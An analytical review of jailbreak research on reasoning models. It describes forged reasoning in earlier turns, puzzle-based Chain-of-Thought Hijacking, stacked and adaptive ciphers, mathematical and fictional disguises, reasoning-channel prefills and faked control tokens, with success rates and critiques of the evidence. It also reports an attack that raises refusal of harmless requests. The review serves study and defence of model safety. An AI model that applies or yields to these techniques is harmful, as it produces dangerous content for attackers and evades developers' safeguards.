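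H-CoT scored between 90% and 98% on the same four models, but on a different set of requests, so the scores do not show which attack is stronger. BrainwashedLLM also needs more access than H-CoT because the attacker has to insert the forged text where the target's own reasoning begins, prefilling the trace. The researchers exclude models that hide their reasoning for this reason. Their result shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can write reasoning that misleads models four times its size, but not that a chat user could deliver that reasoning to a closed model.

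### Forged reasoning in earlier turns

An attacker can also forge the conversation history. In *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure*, Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu (2026) placed invented exchanges before a harmful request. In each exchange, the model appeared to have received an earlier harmful request, reasoned its way to compliance and answered. This extends an older jailbreak for chat models, which used false examples of compliance without reasoning.

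The effect grew with the number of examples. On AdvBench, the share of gpt-oss-20b's answers that were unsafe was 0% without the attack, 2.25% with four examples, 42% with eight and 78.75% with sixteen. Across four open-weight models, the average share rose from 23% to 81% with sixteen examples.

The attack needed both the forged reasoning and its placement in the model's own past turns. When the researchers kept the false conversation but deleted the reasoning from it, gpt-oss-20b gave no unsafe answers, and the average rate of unsafe answers across the four models was below 18%, lower than with no attack. When they kept the reasoning but pasted all the examples into a single user message, gpt-oss-20b again gave no unsafe answers, and the average was 29%. These results are better evidence than H-CoT of a weakness specific to reasoning models, because the same harmful answers without the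 reasoning had no such effect.

The single-message result seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' successful attack on the same model through a user message. However, their forged reasoning dealt with the request at hand, while Zhou and colleagues' examples dealt with other requests. A model that mistook those examples for its own reasoning would still have had to decide about the new request.

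The same technique can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. After sixteen invented exchanges in which the model refused such requests, gpt-oss-20b refused 36.0% of harmless requests, up from 16.2%. An attacker could use this to make a service less useful without obtaining anything harmful from it.

To look for a cause, the researchers recorded the models' internal activations at the last token of each prompt. Without the attack, harmful and harmless requests formed separate clusters. After a history of harmful exchanges, both clusters shifted in much the same direction and became harder to tell apart. The researchers suspect that developers train reasoning models mostly on single requests, leaving the models unprepared for long histories that contain reasoning. As a defense, they trained models on such histories.

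Ordinary chat services do not let users write the model's past turns, and many APIs filter out reasoning that users submit. The attack therefore mainly affects open-weight models and services that accept a conversation history, including reasoning, without checking where it came from.

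## Why does long harmless reasoning weaken refusal?

An attacker can also give the model harmless work that makes it generate long reasoning itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), Zhao, Fu and colleagues combined harmful requests with demanding puzzles and succeeded on 94% to 100% of the requests against four leading commercial models. They propose that the attack works through refusal dilution, in which the model's internal refusal signal weakens as harmless reasoning grows longer. The evidence that length is the cause is much weaker than the evidence that the attack works.

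### A puzzle with a request at the end

The researchers began with a pilot study on s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The model complied with 27% of them when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning.

The pilot contained no puzzle, so the extra reasoning was presumably about the harmful request itself. The prompt in the longest condition also told the model to work through the request at length, and that instruction may encourage a model to carry out the request, regardless of how the length of the reasoning affects refusal.

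In the full attack, a second language model writes a difficult puzzle, such as a Sudoku or a logic grid, and adds the harmful request at the end. The target model often reasons for more than five minutes before it answers. A program checks whether the target refused and how long it reasoned, and the second model uses this feedback to improve the next prompt. The attacker only needs to be able to send prompts to the target.

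Zhao and colleagues compared the attack with three earlier ones, which they ran themselves. The table shows attack success rates on 100 HarmBench requests.

| Model | Mousetrap | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44% | 60% | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 65% | 47% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 60% | 66% | 61% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 11% | 5% | 94% |

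The attack also reached 100% on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, but it was also one of the targets, and the paper cites it as an example of a model that can write the puzzles. Lenient judging could have inflated the rates, but the researchers used the same standard for all four attacks, so leniency alone is unlikely to explain the gap on Claude 4 Sonnet. The team reported the attack to developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI before publication.

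### The refusal direction

To look for a cause, the researchers turned to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers. For every token, each layer produces an activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Earlier work on chat models had found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the space of these activations. Zhao and colleagues looked for the same direction in a reasoning model by comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless requests:

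v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ_harmful and μ_harmless are the two averages, and dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. This v is the refusal direction. The refusal component measures how far a particular activation h points along it:

R = ⟨h, v⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. In a toy case with two numbers instead of thousands, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then R = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting R times v from h removes the refusal direction and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The refusal component is now zero, and everything unrelated to v is unchanged.

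Two interventions tested whether the direction affects behavior:

- **Removing it.** On harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set, attack success rose from 11% to 91%.
- **Adding it.** On harmless requests, compliance fell from 94% to 1%.

The refusal direction therefore helps cause refusal in Qwen3-14B, since changing it changes what the model does. But removing the direction eliminates the signal entirely, whereas long reasoning would only have to weaken it. The interventions do not show how far R must fall before the model complies. The researchers also acknowledge that refusal may depend on other mechanisms that this measure misses.

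### From 1,000 to 47,000 tokens of reasoning

The researchers then measured R after different amounts of puzzle-solving. They placed the same puzzle before harmless requests, plainly harmful requests, and harmful requests inside an old role-play jailbreak. Starting from a trace with 47,000 tokens of work on the puzzle, they cut tokens from the middle to make five shorter versions, the shortest with 1,000 tokens. They measured R at the last token of each version.

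R fell for both kinds of harmful request as the reasoning grew longer, most of all in the later layers. It changed little for harmless requests. A smaller test on gpt-oss-20b, with 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, showed a similar but weaker trend.

Every version begins and ends with the same text because the cuts come from the middle, so the ending cannot account for the difference. But cutting creates a sudden jump that the model would not normally write. A more serious limitation is that the researchers measured R at the end of the puzzle work, before the model considered the request in the original trace. R could rise again once the model's reasoning reaches the request. The researchers also reported R for each length, but not the share of requests that the model went on to refuse.

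### What the attention ratio measures

Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, the process a model uses to draw on earlier tokens as it writes the next one. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so more weight on new text leaves less for old text.

A harmful request of 50 tokens makes up 4.8% of the text (50/1,050) when it accompanies 1,000 tokens of reasoning, but only 0.1% when it accompanies 47,000. If an attention head spread its attention evenly, the request would lose almost all of its weight. Real heads do not spread attention evenly and can concentrate on a few relevant tokens in a very long text, so the calculation shows only how long reasoning could dilute the request.

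The researchers did not measure this share. Their attention ratio compares two parts of the prompt:

attention ratio = weight on the harmful request / weight on the puzzle's text in the prompt

A longer trace reduces the attention on both parts of the ratio, so the effect cancels out. If the puzzle's text has 250 tokens and a head spreads its attention evenly, the ratio is 50/250, or 0.2, whether the trace has 1,000 tokens or 47,000.

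In Qwen3-14B, the ratio fell from 0.190 at 1,000 tokens to 0.158 at 4,000. This is a real change, but it means that attention within the prompt moved from the request toward the puzzle, as one would expect of any model working on a puzzle. The measurements also end at 4,000 tokens, whereas the researchers tracked R over 47,000.

Researchers came closer to measuring crowding by mapping the model's attention as it began its harmful answer in ten examples of the attack. Most of the attention went to the harmless reasoning and little to the request. Without similar maps for requests that the model refused, it is hard to tell whether this pattern causes compliance or simply occurs after any long reasoning trace.

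Finally, the researchers disabled the heads whose attention ratio fell most as the reasoning grew. This reduced R more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads, and heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers. (The paper describes selecting 60 heads in its text but six in its chart captions.) These heads evidently help produce the refusal signal. Showing that the attack works through them would require restoring their attention to the request during an attack and checking whether the model refuses again.

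### Length or disguise?

Chain-of-Thought Hijacking lengthens the reasoning, but it also works the harmful request into the language of the puzzle, which makes the request harder to recognize, and refines each prompt with feedback from the target model. Either of these additions could produce much of the attack's success. In AE-CoT, the automated version of H-CoT, removing a mild rewording also weakened the attack more than removing the repeated search did.

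*Distractor-Based Jailbreaking Attacks in Language Models* (Rowney and Ying, 2026) tested harmless distractions without the refinement. Its 50 fixed templates surrounded requests from AdvBench with a fictional setting, abstract side tasks and redundant remarks. The prompts succeeded in about 7.5% of trials on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 13.4% on Ministral-8B. These low rates only hint that refinement matters, because the models, judge and distractions all differ from those of Zhao and colleagues. Words such as "ethical" appeared more often in the reasoning behind jailbroken answers than in the reasoning about ordinary harmless requests, so the models retained some sign of the problem even when they complied.

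Zhao and colleagues' own test of reasoning effort provides little evidence that longer reasoning is what weakens refusal. They attacked GPT-5-mini with 50 HarmBench requests at three reasoning-effort settings and succeeded on 72% at minimal, 76% at low and 68% at high, a difference of only four requests between the highest and lowest rates. With 50 requests, each rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the test cannot detect a modest effect in either direction.

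Still, an attack that depended on long reasoning should have had trouble at minimal reasoning effort. One possible explanation is that the model still works through the puzzle in its answer, which would put harmless text before the harmful part. Zhao and colleagues also note that the effort setting is not the same as the visible length of the reasoning.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) better separates the effect of length from that of disguise. It takes 100 requests from AdvBench and either states each one outright or splits it into pieces that the model has to put together. It then hides the request or its pieces in text from books. The table gives the average share of safe responses across 15 models, counting a response as unsafe only if it fully carries out the request.

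| Book text added | Request stated outright | Request split into pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 55% |
| Up to 16,000 tokens | 96% | 43% |
| Up to 64,000 tokens | 95% | 42% |

Adding 64,000 tokens of harmless text to a plain request lowered safety by 5 percentage points. Splitting the request to disguise it lowered safety by 45 points with no added text. Adding text made the split requests more effective, but splitting caused most of the drop in safety. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, since its safety on plain requests fell from 100% to 55% as the text grew.

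The harmless text in this experiment was part of the prompt. A model can ignore pages from a novel more easily than a puzzle it has to solve, so the result does not rule out dilution by the model's own reasoning. But it shows that most models can still refuse a request that makes up only a tiny share of the text, as long as the request's meaning is plain.

More reasoning also made gpt-oss-120b safer on the split requests. At 64,000 tokens, its safety rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. To find out why, Fu and colleagues read the traces of the smaller gpt-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. At low effort, 72.7% of its responses put the request together without recognizing that it was harmful, compared with 13.0% at high effort. The content of the reasoning may therefore matter more than its length, since the extra reasoning here was about the request, whereas in Chain-of-Thought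 Hijacking most of it is about the puzzle.

### Making the reasoning longer or shorter

Other studies from 2026 changed the length of the reasoning without adding a puzzle. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning off in three models DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On StrongREJECT's plain requests, attack success fell from 70.9% to 3.1% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 53.7% to 0.5% in the 14-billion-parameter model. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 also fell, from 50.0% to 19.3%.

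They also capped the reasoning at lengths from 1,024 tokens down to almost none. On StrongREJECT, attack success fell steadily as the cap tightened. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, it stayed high down to 32 tokens and dropped sharply only near zero. Dilution does not explain that result, because 32 tokens of reasoning can hardly dilute a request. The damage seems to begin when these models start to reason. Yin and colleagues had found a sudden drop in the refusal signal at the very end of the reasoning. They likewise reported that cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

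The effect of longer reasoning on refusal depends on the model. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested four open-weight models on 2,500 harmful requests, most of them disguised, and 2,885 harmless ones. They cut each reasoning trace at several points and made the model answer. In other runs, they made the model keep reasoning by blocking the marker that ends it. More reasoning tended to increase compliance with both kinds of request in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning, but it tended to increase refusal of both in gpt-oss-20b. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point changed little.

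That last result is hard to explain by simple dilution, in which every additional token should weaken refusal a little further. It fits better with the study's finding that models usually settle on an outcome early. Once a model had written a fifth of its trace, different continuations rarely led to different outcomes. A classifier using the activations at the first reasoning token could already predict whether the model would refuse, scoring between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance.

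This suggests a rival explanation of Chain-of-Thought Hijacking. The disguised prompt may look harmless to the model from the start, in which case the long reasoning is a by-product and not the cause of the weakened refusal. Ri and colleagues leave open whether jailbreaks work this way. Applying their classifier to the puzzle prompts would help test this, because the reasoning cannot have weakened a signal that was already weak at the first token.

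Shortening a model's reasoning does not reliably make it safer, so long reasoning may not be harmful in itself. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares models' responses to 400 plain HarmBench requests before and after developers' usual methods of shortening reasoning to save computing power. Qwen3-8B responded safely to 68.8% of the requests with its normal reasoning and to between 58.0% and 65.3% with shorter reasoning, depending on the method. Most of these methods retrain the model, which can damage its safety training regardless of length. The simplest only instructs the model to be concise. It lowered the rate to 63.0% in Qwen3-8B but hardly changed it in two smaller models. A different base model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, improved from 71.5% to 82.2% after training that rewarded both brevity and safety. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the method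 matters more than the length alone.

### Reasoning depth under attack

None of these three studies combined longer reasoning with a jailbreak designed to exploit it. *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing older jailbreaks on the same models with reasoning off and with up to 4,096 tokens of it. Without a jailbreak, Qwen3-8B refused nearly every AdvBench request in both modes. Under FlipAttack, which scrambles the text of the request, its refusal rate fell from 92.3% with reasoning off to 57.4% with reasoning on. It fell by 12.5 percentage points under a persuasion attack and by 6.4 points under another attack that disguises the text. GLM-4.6 also refused less with reasoning on under all three attacks.

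Adding an instruction to reason at length made the jailbreaks stronger, but the instruction alone had little effect on refusal. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate under FlipAttack fell to 29.0% when the instruction was added, but stayed at 98.3% with the instruction and no jailbreak.

Wu and colleagues report the same fragility in mathematics. When they wrapped AIME problems in an irrelevant story, the accuracy of Qwen3-14B fell by 2.9 percentage points with reasoning off and by 16.3 points with the longest reasoning. They call this drop "alignment collapse", although they measured accuracy, not safety. On the wrapped problems, the model was still more accurate with reasoning (32.9%) than without it (28.8%).

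The greater ability that reasoning gives a model may also explain part of the jailbreak result. A model has to decode a scrambled request before it can carry it out, and reasoning helps it do so. If the evaluator counted some confused answers as refusals, turning reasoning off would make the model look safer than it was.

*On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of misleading safety. The study reduced the memory that three models need, without shortening their reasoning, and attacked them with H-CoT and Mousetrap. Some of the memory-saving methods compress the cache in which a model stores information about earlier tokens. Two of these lowered the average harmfulness of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's answers to H-CoT from 2.92 to 0.78 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 5, but both also reduced its accuracy on AIME from 46.7%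 to 20.0%. The models did not refuse more often, but their attempts to help failed, so a lower attack success rate can come from a weaker model rather than a safer one.

Wu and colleagues also propose dilution as the cause of their results, and they ran the most direct test of it. After the model finished reasoning, they inserted the original prompt again, right before the answer. Under FlipAttack, this raised Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 57.4% to 64.6%, recovering about 7 of the 35 points lost to reasoning. It recovered less than 1 of the 12.5 points lost under the persuasion attack, and all of the smaller loss under the third attack. Repeating the prompt should have helped more if distance from it were the main problem. However, the repeated prompt still contained the jailbreak, so it did not state the harmful request in plain words.

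## Do puzzles, ciphers and plans hide a harmful request?

Some jailbreaks disguise a harmful request so that its meaning appears only as the model works on a task. In 2024 and 2025 these disguises worked against most leading models. By 2026 the strongest models resisted familiar ciphers almost every time, but less familiar disguises could still work.

| Form of the request | What the model must do | When it could recognize the harm |
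|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | Decode the text and answer it | Once it has decoded the text |
| A problem in mathematics, logic or planning | Solve the problem and express the solution in real terms | When real people, objects or actions take the place of symbols or gaps |
| Detailed fiction | Write a story and keep adding detail | When the detail would be usable outside the story |

Unlike the other two, fiction usually leaves the subject visible from the start. It disguises the purpose of the request more than its meaning.

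### Stacked ciphers

Single ciphers had become much less effective by early 2025, so Yao, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined them in *A Mousetrap*. Their attack, Mousetrap, rewrites a request with up to three reversible transformations of its characters, words or sentences. The prompt includes instructions for undoing them and for answering from a villain's point of view.

The researchers began with 50 severe requests, all of which o1-mini (September 2024) refused to answer when asked directly. They excluded the requests that succeeded with a single transformation, then tried each of the rest ten times at each number of layers from one to five. The average number of successes rose to 6.3 out of ten at three layers, then fell as o1-mini made more mistakes rebuilding the request. Excluding those requests makes a single layer look less effective than it is, but does not explain the fall after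 three layers.

Mousetrap works partly through ordinary role-play. On the eight most resistant requests, adding the villain role raised the average to seven successes out of ten. Telling the model to write out its decoding made the attack less effective, probably because the request then appeared in plain words and was easier to recognize.

In the main test, the program could try one, two and three layers in turn, and an attack counted only if all three attempts with the same number of layers succeeded. Mousetrap succeeded on 96% of requests to o1-mini, 86% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and 98% to Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025). A stricter setting of Google's safety filter lowered the Gemini figure to 70%. The attack does not depend on extended reasoning, since it worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does none. Newer models resisted better. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Mousetrap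 succeeded on no more than a quarter of requests to o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Choosing the difficulty

SEAL, an attack that Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Three Minds, One Legend*, adjusts the difficulty to the target. It has eight ciphers in four groups and stacks up to six of them inside a fictional pretext. After a failure, the program becomes less likely to choose ciphers from the groups it has just used. It picks group g with probability

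π(g) = e^S(g) / Σ e^S(g′)

where S(g) is the group's current score and the sum covers all four groups. If the scores are equal, each group has a probability of 25%. If failures lower one group's score by 1, its probability drops to about 11% and the others rise to about 30% each. When several attempts fail, the program adds another layer.

Nguyen and colleagues first tested 1,583 requests from four benchmarks on o4-mini, using one cipher at a time. At least one cipher worked on 81% of the requests. The researchers drew their final 125 requests from the rest, which o4-mini had refused under every cipher. The table compares SEAL with AutoDAN, which uses a language model to rewrite prompts and was the best of 11 earlier attacks.

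| Model | AutoDAN | SEAL, random ciphers | SEAL, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 53.6% | 68.8% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.6% | 65.6% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.2% | 96.8% | 100% |

The adaptive version appears to gain as much as 20 percentage points, but it also gets more attempts. With the adaptive version, a request counts as broken if any combination works, while the random version's success is measured separately for each number of layers. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, random ciphers succeeded on 53.6% of requests with two layers and 65.6% with three. If those outcomes were independent, one attempt of each kind would break 1 − (0.464 × 0.344), or 84%, of the requests. They are probably not independent, because some requests are harder than others, but SEAL also makes many more than two attempts. Repetition alone could therefore account for most of the gain.

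Difficulty itself affects the success rate. With random ciphers, the rate rose steeply from one layer to two, rose slightly at three, and declined from four onward. An attacker who can try several levels does not need to know in advance which one works best against the target.

### Mathematics, logic and plans

A mathematical disguise replaces the request with a math problem, whereas a cipher only encodes it. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics* (2024) introduced one such attack, MathPrompt, in which a helper model turns the request into a problem in set theory, algebra and logic. The target model must solve the problem and illustrate the solution with a real-world example, which contains the harmful material. MathPrompt's average success rate across 13 models was 73.6%.

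Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, tested whether the attack worked because of the mathematical notation or because of the rewriting. In three versions, a helper model rewrote each request as a real problem in set theory, formal logic or quantum mechanics. In three others, a simple program added mathematical notation but left the original words readable. On the four models tested with both kinds, the rewritten requests succeeded 56% of the time on HarmBench, compared with 11% for those with only added notation and 8% for plain requests.

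Notation alone evidently does little to hide a harmful request. But the two kinds of prompt also differed in length and accompanying instructions, so the depth of the rewriting may not explain the whole gap. The quantum-mechanics version was the weakest of the three rewritten prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its labels, often ordinary words, revealed the meaning.

Translating a harmful request into formal logic also hides it incompletely, because the predicates in a logical formula usually have ordinary words as names. *Logic Jailbreak* (2025) attributes the success of such translations to safety training that consists mostly of ordinary language. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) replaced the predicate names with synonyms, which leaves the logical form unchanged, and concluded that success depends partly on something other than the form.

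Another variant replaces sensitive words with symbols and prompts the model to reason backward from an outcome to the steps that could have produced it. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) reports that it succeeded 45.77% of the time on o1.

Planning attacks leave the model to work out the goal. The "planning and reasoning" category in *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, includes attacks that break a harmful goal into smaller tasks or pieces. The survey cautions that researchers have often tested these attacks only in controlled settings or on particular reasoning models.

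Fu and colleagues split harmful requests into pieces and found that models responded safely less often when the pieces were connected in more complex ways. With no added text, the average share of safe responses was 60% when the model had to join two pieces, 54% when it had to follow a chain of three, and 52% when it also had to infer a missing link between four. The models assembled harmless requests of the same kind with high accuracy, so assembling the pieces was not their main difficulty.

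### Fiction that fills in the details

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe FicDetail, an attack that needs no code or symbols. The attacker asks a model for a story about a talented person who commits a serious wrong, then uses two more turns to ask for technical and procedural detail. Each turn looks like a normal request for a richer story, and the model's own earlier text makes the next step seem natural.

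The researchers tested all 520 AdvBench requests on three reasoning models, each alongside a similar model that answers directly. A response counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the highest harmfulness score.

| Reasoning model | Success rate | Comparison model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 71.2% | GPT-4o | 87.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 73.4% | Qwen2.5-32B | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | DeepSeek-V3 | 89.4% |

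An older fiction attack, DeepInception, reached only 27.0% on o1-preview, so adding detail gradually seems to matter. The reasoning models were somewhat harder to jailbreak, although Lu and colleagues argue that the harmful answers these models gave were more detailed.

FicDetail had its lowest success rate, 21.9%, against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Mousetrap succeeded on 87.5% of AdvBench requests to the same version of that model. The two teams used different judges and allowed different numbers of attempts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that resistance to one disguise is a poor predictor of resistance to another.

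### Does a stronger model see through the disguise?

A weak model may be safe from a cipher simply because it cannot read it. The attack succeeds only if the model decodes the request and then complies:

p(success) = p(decodes) × p(complies | decodes)

Greater capability raises the first term but may lower the second if the model also becomes better at recognizing the harm, so the overall effect could be positive or negative.

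*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) is an early study of how a code's difficulty affects a jailbreak. The researchers taught models a random code within the conversation and varied its difficulty. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini refused requests in easy codes and produced gibberish in hard ones, so the attack worked best at intermediate difficulty. The researchers suggest that translation uses up capacity the model needs to judge safety.

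They also concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, but their main results only partly support this. On HarmBench, the attack succeeded more often against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (86.3% of requests) than against the weaker Claude 3 Haiku (82.1%), but less often against GPT-4o (59.1%) than against the weaker GPT-4o-mini (64.1%). None of these models does extended reasoning.

We can estimate both terms for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from SEAL's results. The last column shows the success rate divided by the share of requests that the model decoded.

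| Layers | Requests decoded | Attack success | Compliance after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.6% | 2% |
| 2 | 99% | 53.6% | 54% |
| 3 | 92% | 65.6% | 72% |

The second layer hardly affected decoding, but it greatly increased compliance. The model's safety judgment failed well before its ability to read the text did. (The one-layer figure is probably too low for harmful requests in general, since the researchers had picked requests that resisted single ciphers on o4-mini.)

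Nguyen and colleagues also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off. Reasoning seemed to help against one cipher layer, but from two layers onward the attack succeeded more often with reasoning on, and its success rate peaked at three layers instead of two. So for hard ciphers on this model, better decoding outweighed any improvement in recognizing harmful requests.

Newer models shift the balance toward recognition, though unevenly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of mathematical disguises, success on HarmBench was lowest at the two extremes of capability:

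- **Vicuna-13B**, an old and weak model, gave harmful answers to 21% to 45% of the rewritten requests, partly because it failed to understand them.
- **GPT-4o-mini** gave harmful answers to 50% to 60%.
- **GPT-5** gave harmful answers to 13% to 32%. OpenAI's filters blocked some biology requests before they reached the model, which accounts for part of its resistance.

Capable models do not always recognize a harmful request that has been split up. On Fu and colleagues' split requests with no added text, GPT-5.2 responded safely 85% of the time on average, compared with 24% for the older GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro, which is also recent and capable, responded safely only 35% of the time. Developers' choices in safety training probably explain much of that difference.

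Familiar encodings had largely stopped working on the strongest models by 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports 46,956 attempts on each of two Anthropic models, using fixed disguises that included encodings, ciphers, split text and role-play. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The success rate was 0.17% on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Even if every success had involved a different request, only about 1% of the 7,826 requests would have succeeded on Opus 4.8.

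An attack that rewrote its prompts after each refusal succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. Adaptation therefore still helps an attacker, but this attack changed the presentation of the request rather than the difficulty of decoding it, so the result is little evidence about SEAL's strategy. The near-zero success rate for fixed disguises also doesn't extend to every code. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could learn an unfamiliar cipher in conversation, and that their safety training was much weaker when they used it.

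### Did the model answer the original request?

A model that decodes a request incorrectly may answer a different question, and a judge may still count the answer as harmful. A fictional answer can also sound convincing without containing any usable information. If such cases are common, published success rates overstate the danger.

The attacks' designers took different precautions. Yao and colleagues used only transformations that the model can reverse exactly. Nguyen and colleagues had a judge score harmfulness and relevance, then read every response the judge flagged. They found at least one harmless answer with the maximum harmfulness score. Huang and colleagues found many false positives and had people keep only answers that were practical, accurate and specific. The results of the mathematical attacks are less certain because Zhang and colleagues relied on an automated judge alone.

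For FicDetail, five volunteers compared 150 pairs of answers, and the reported share of usable answers was 82.7%. Lu and colleagues concede that the attack sometimes produces only fiction. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of encoded attacks on models that read images, instead tightened the judge's instructions to stop counting answers that only repeat the request.

Human review can remove irrelevant answers, but it may miss subtle errors. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured errors by using questions with known answers, including school mathematics problems that the researchers had trained a model to refuse. Some jailbreaks did not reduce accuracy, but one that repeatedly rewrites the prompt cut it by up to 91%. The loss was no smaller in larger models.

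In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy less in more capable models. They tested five Claude models on multiple-choice science questions using 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, but Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost only 7.7%. Much of the difference arose because stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions of recall.

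The choice of attacks may explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which preserve the original question for any model able to recover it. An attack that rewrites the question can lose part of its meaning, which even a more capable target cannot recover. Zhu and colleagues also reported the best of ten ways of asking each question, which favors the jailbroken models, and they measured accuracy rather than willingness to help. Their results still weaken the objection for ciphers on strong models, because when such an attack gets past the safety check, the answer is likely to be about as good as the model's normal work.

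## What if the attacker can write the model's reasoning directly?

An attacker who can write inside the model's turn doesn't need to disguise a request. In 2025 and 2026, researchers with this access got harmful answers from nearly every open-weight model they tested and from some commercial ones. But forged reasoning alone often had almost no effect. It usually worked only when the researchers also made the reasoning look finished, began the answer themselves, or imitated the model's safety check.

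An attacker who cannot use a prefill can type imitations of the control tokens into an ordinary message, so that the text after them looks like the model wrote it. This can work because the software processes the typed text as real control tokens, or because the model has learned to respond to text that looks like them.

### Forged reasoning with and without an answer

In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (September 2026), Brůna, Bridges and Ek separated the effect of forged reasoning from that of a prefilled answer. They tested 100 AdvBench requests on three models. They sent each request six ways, with and without forged reasoning under each of three conditions: no prefilled answer, a fixed opening that agrees to help, and an opening that also names the subject of the request.

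An older chat model with no safety restrictions wrote the forged reasoning. DeepSeek's service let the researchers place it directly in the reasoning trace. The other two services did not, so the researchers put a block that looked like reasoning at the start of the answer.

| Answer opening | Forged reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
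| None | No | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| None | Yes | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | No | 78% | 19% | 1% |
| Fixed | Yes | 99% | 65% | 1% |
| Names the subject | No | 83% | 56% | 1% |
| Names the subject | Yes | 97% | 76% | 0% |

On DeepSeek V4 Flash, forged reasoning did not raise the attack's success rate by itself, but it added 46 percentage points when a fixed opening followed it. The researchers also counted partial successes, in which a model wrote more than one harmful sentence and then stopped. With only the fixed opening, the model began harmful answers to 41 requests and stopped partway through 22 of them. Adding forged reasoning raised the number it began to 68 and reduced the number it left unfinished to 3. The forged reasoning evidently made the model less likely to stop once it had begun a harmful answer.

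Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every combination. It may have detected that someone else had written the text, an ability that *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found in several frontier models.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was both the judge and one of the targets. One of the researchers rescored 100 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 92. Google leaves the safety filter for Gemini 3 off by default, so the 99% was measured without it.

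### Why an unfinished sentence matters

Brůna and colleagues explain the result by the probability of the next token:

p(next token | request, forged reasoning, answer opening)

The forged reasoning ended with a complete sentence, which many different tokens can plausibly follow. These include the first words of a refusal, which safety training has made likely after a harmful request. The fixed opening stopped mid-sentence, so the model puts most of the probability on tokens that finish the sentence, and it starts to help by finishing it.

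The researchers did not measure these probabilities. DeepSeek V4 Flash has open weights, so someone could check the explanation directly.

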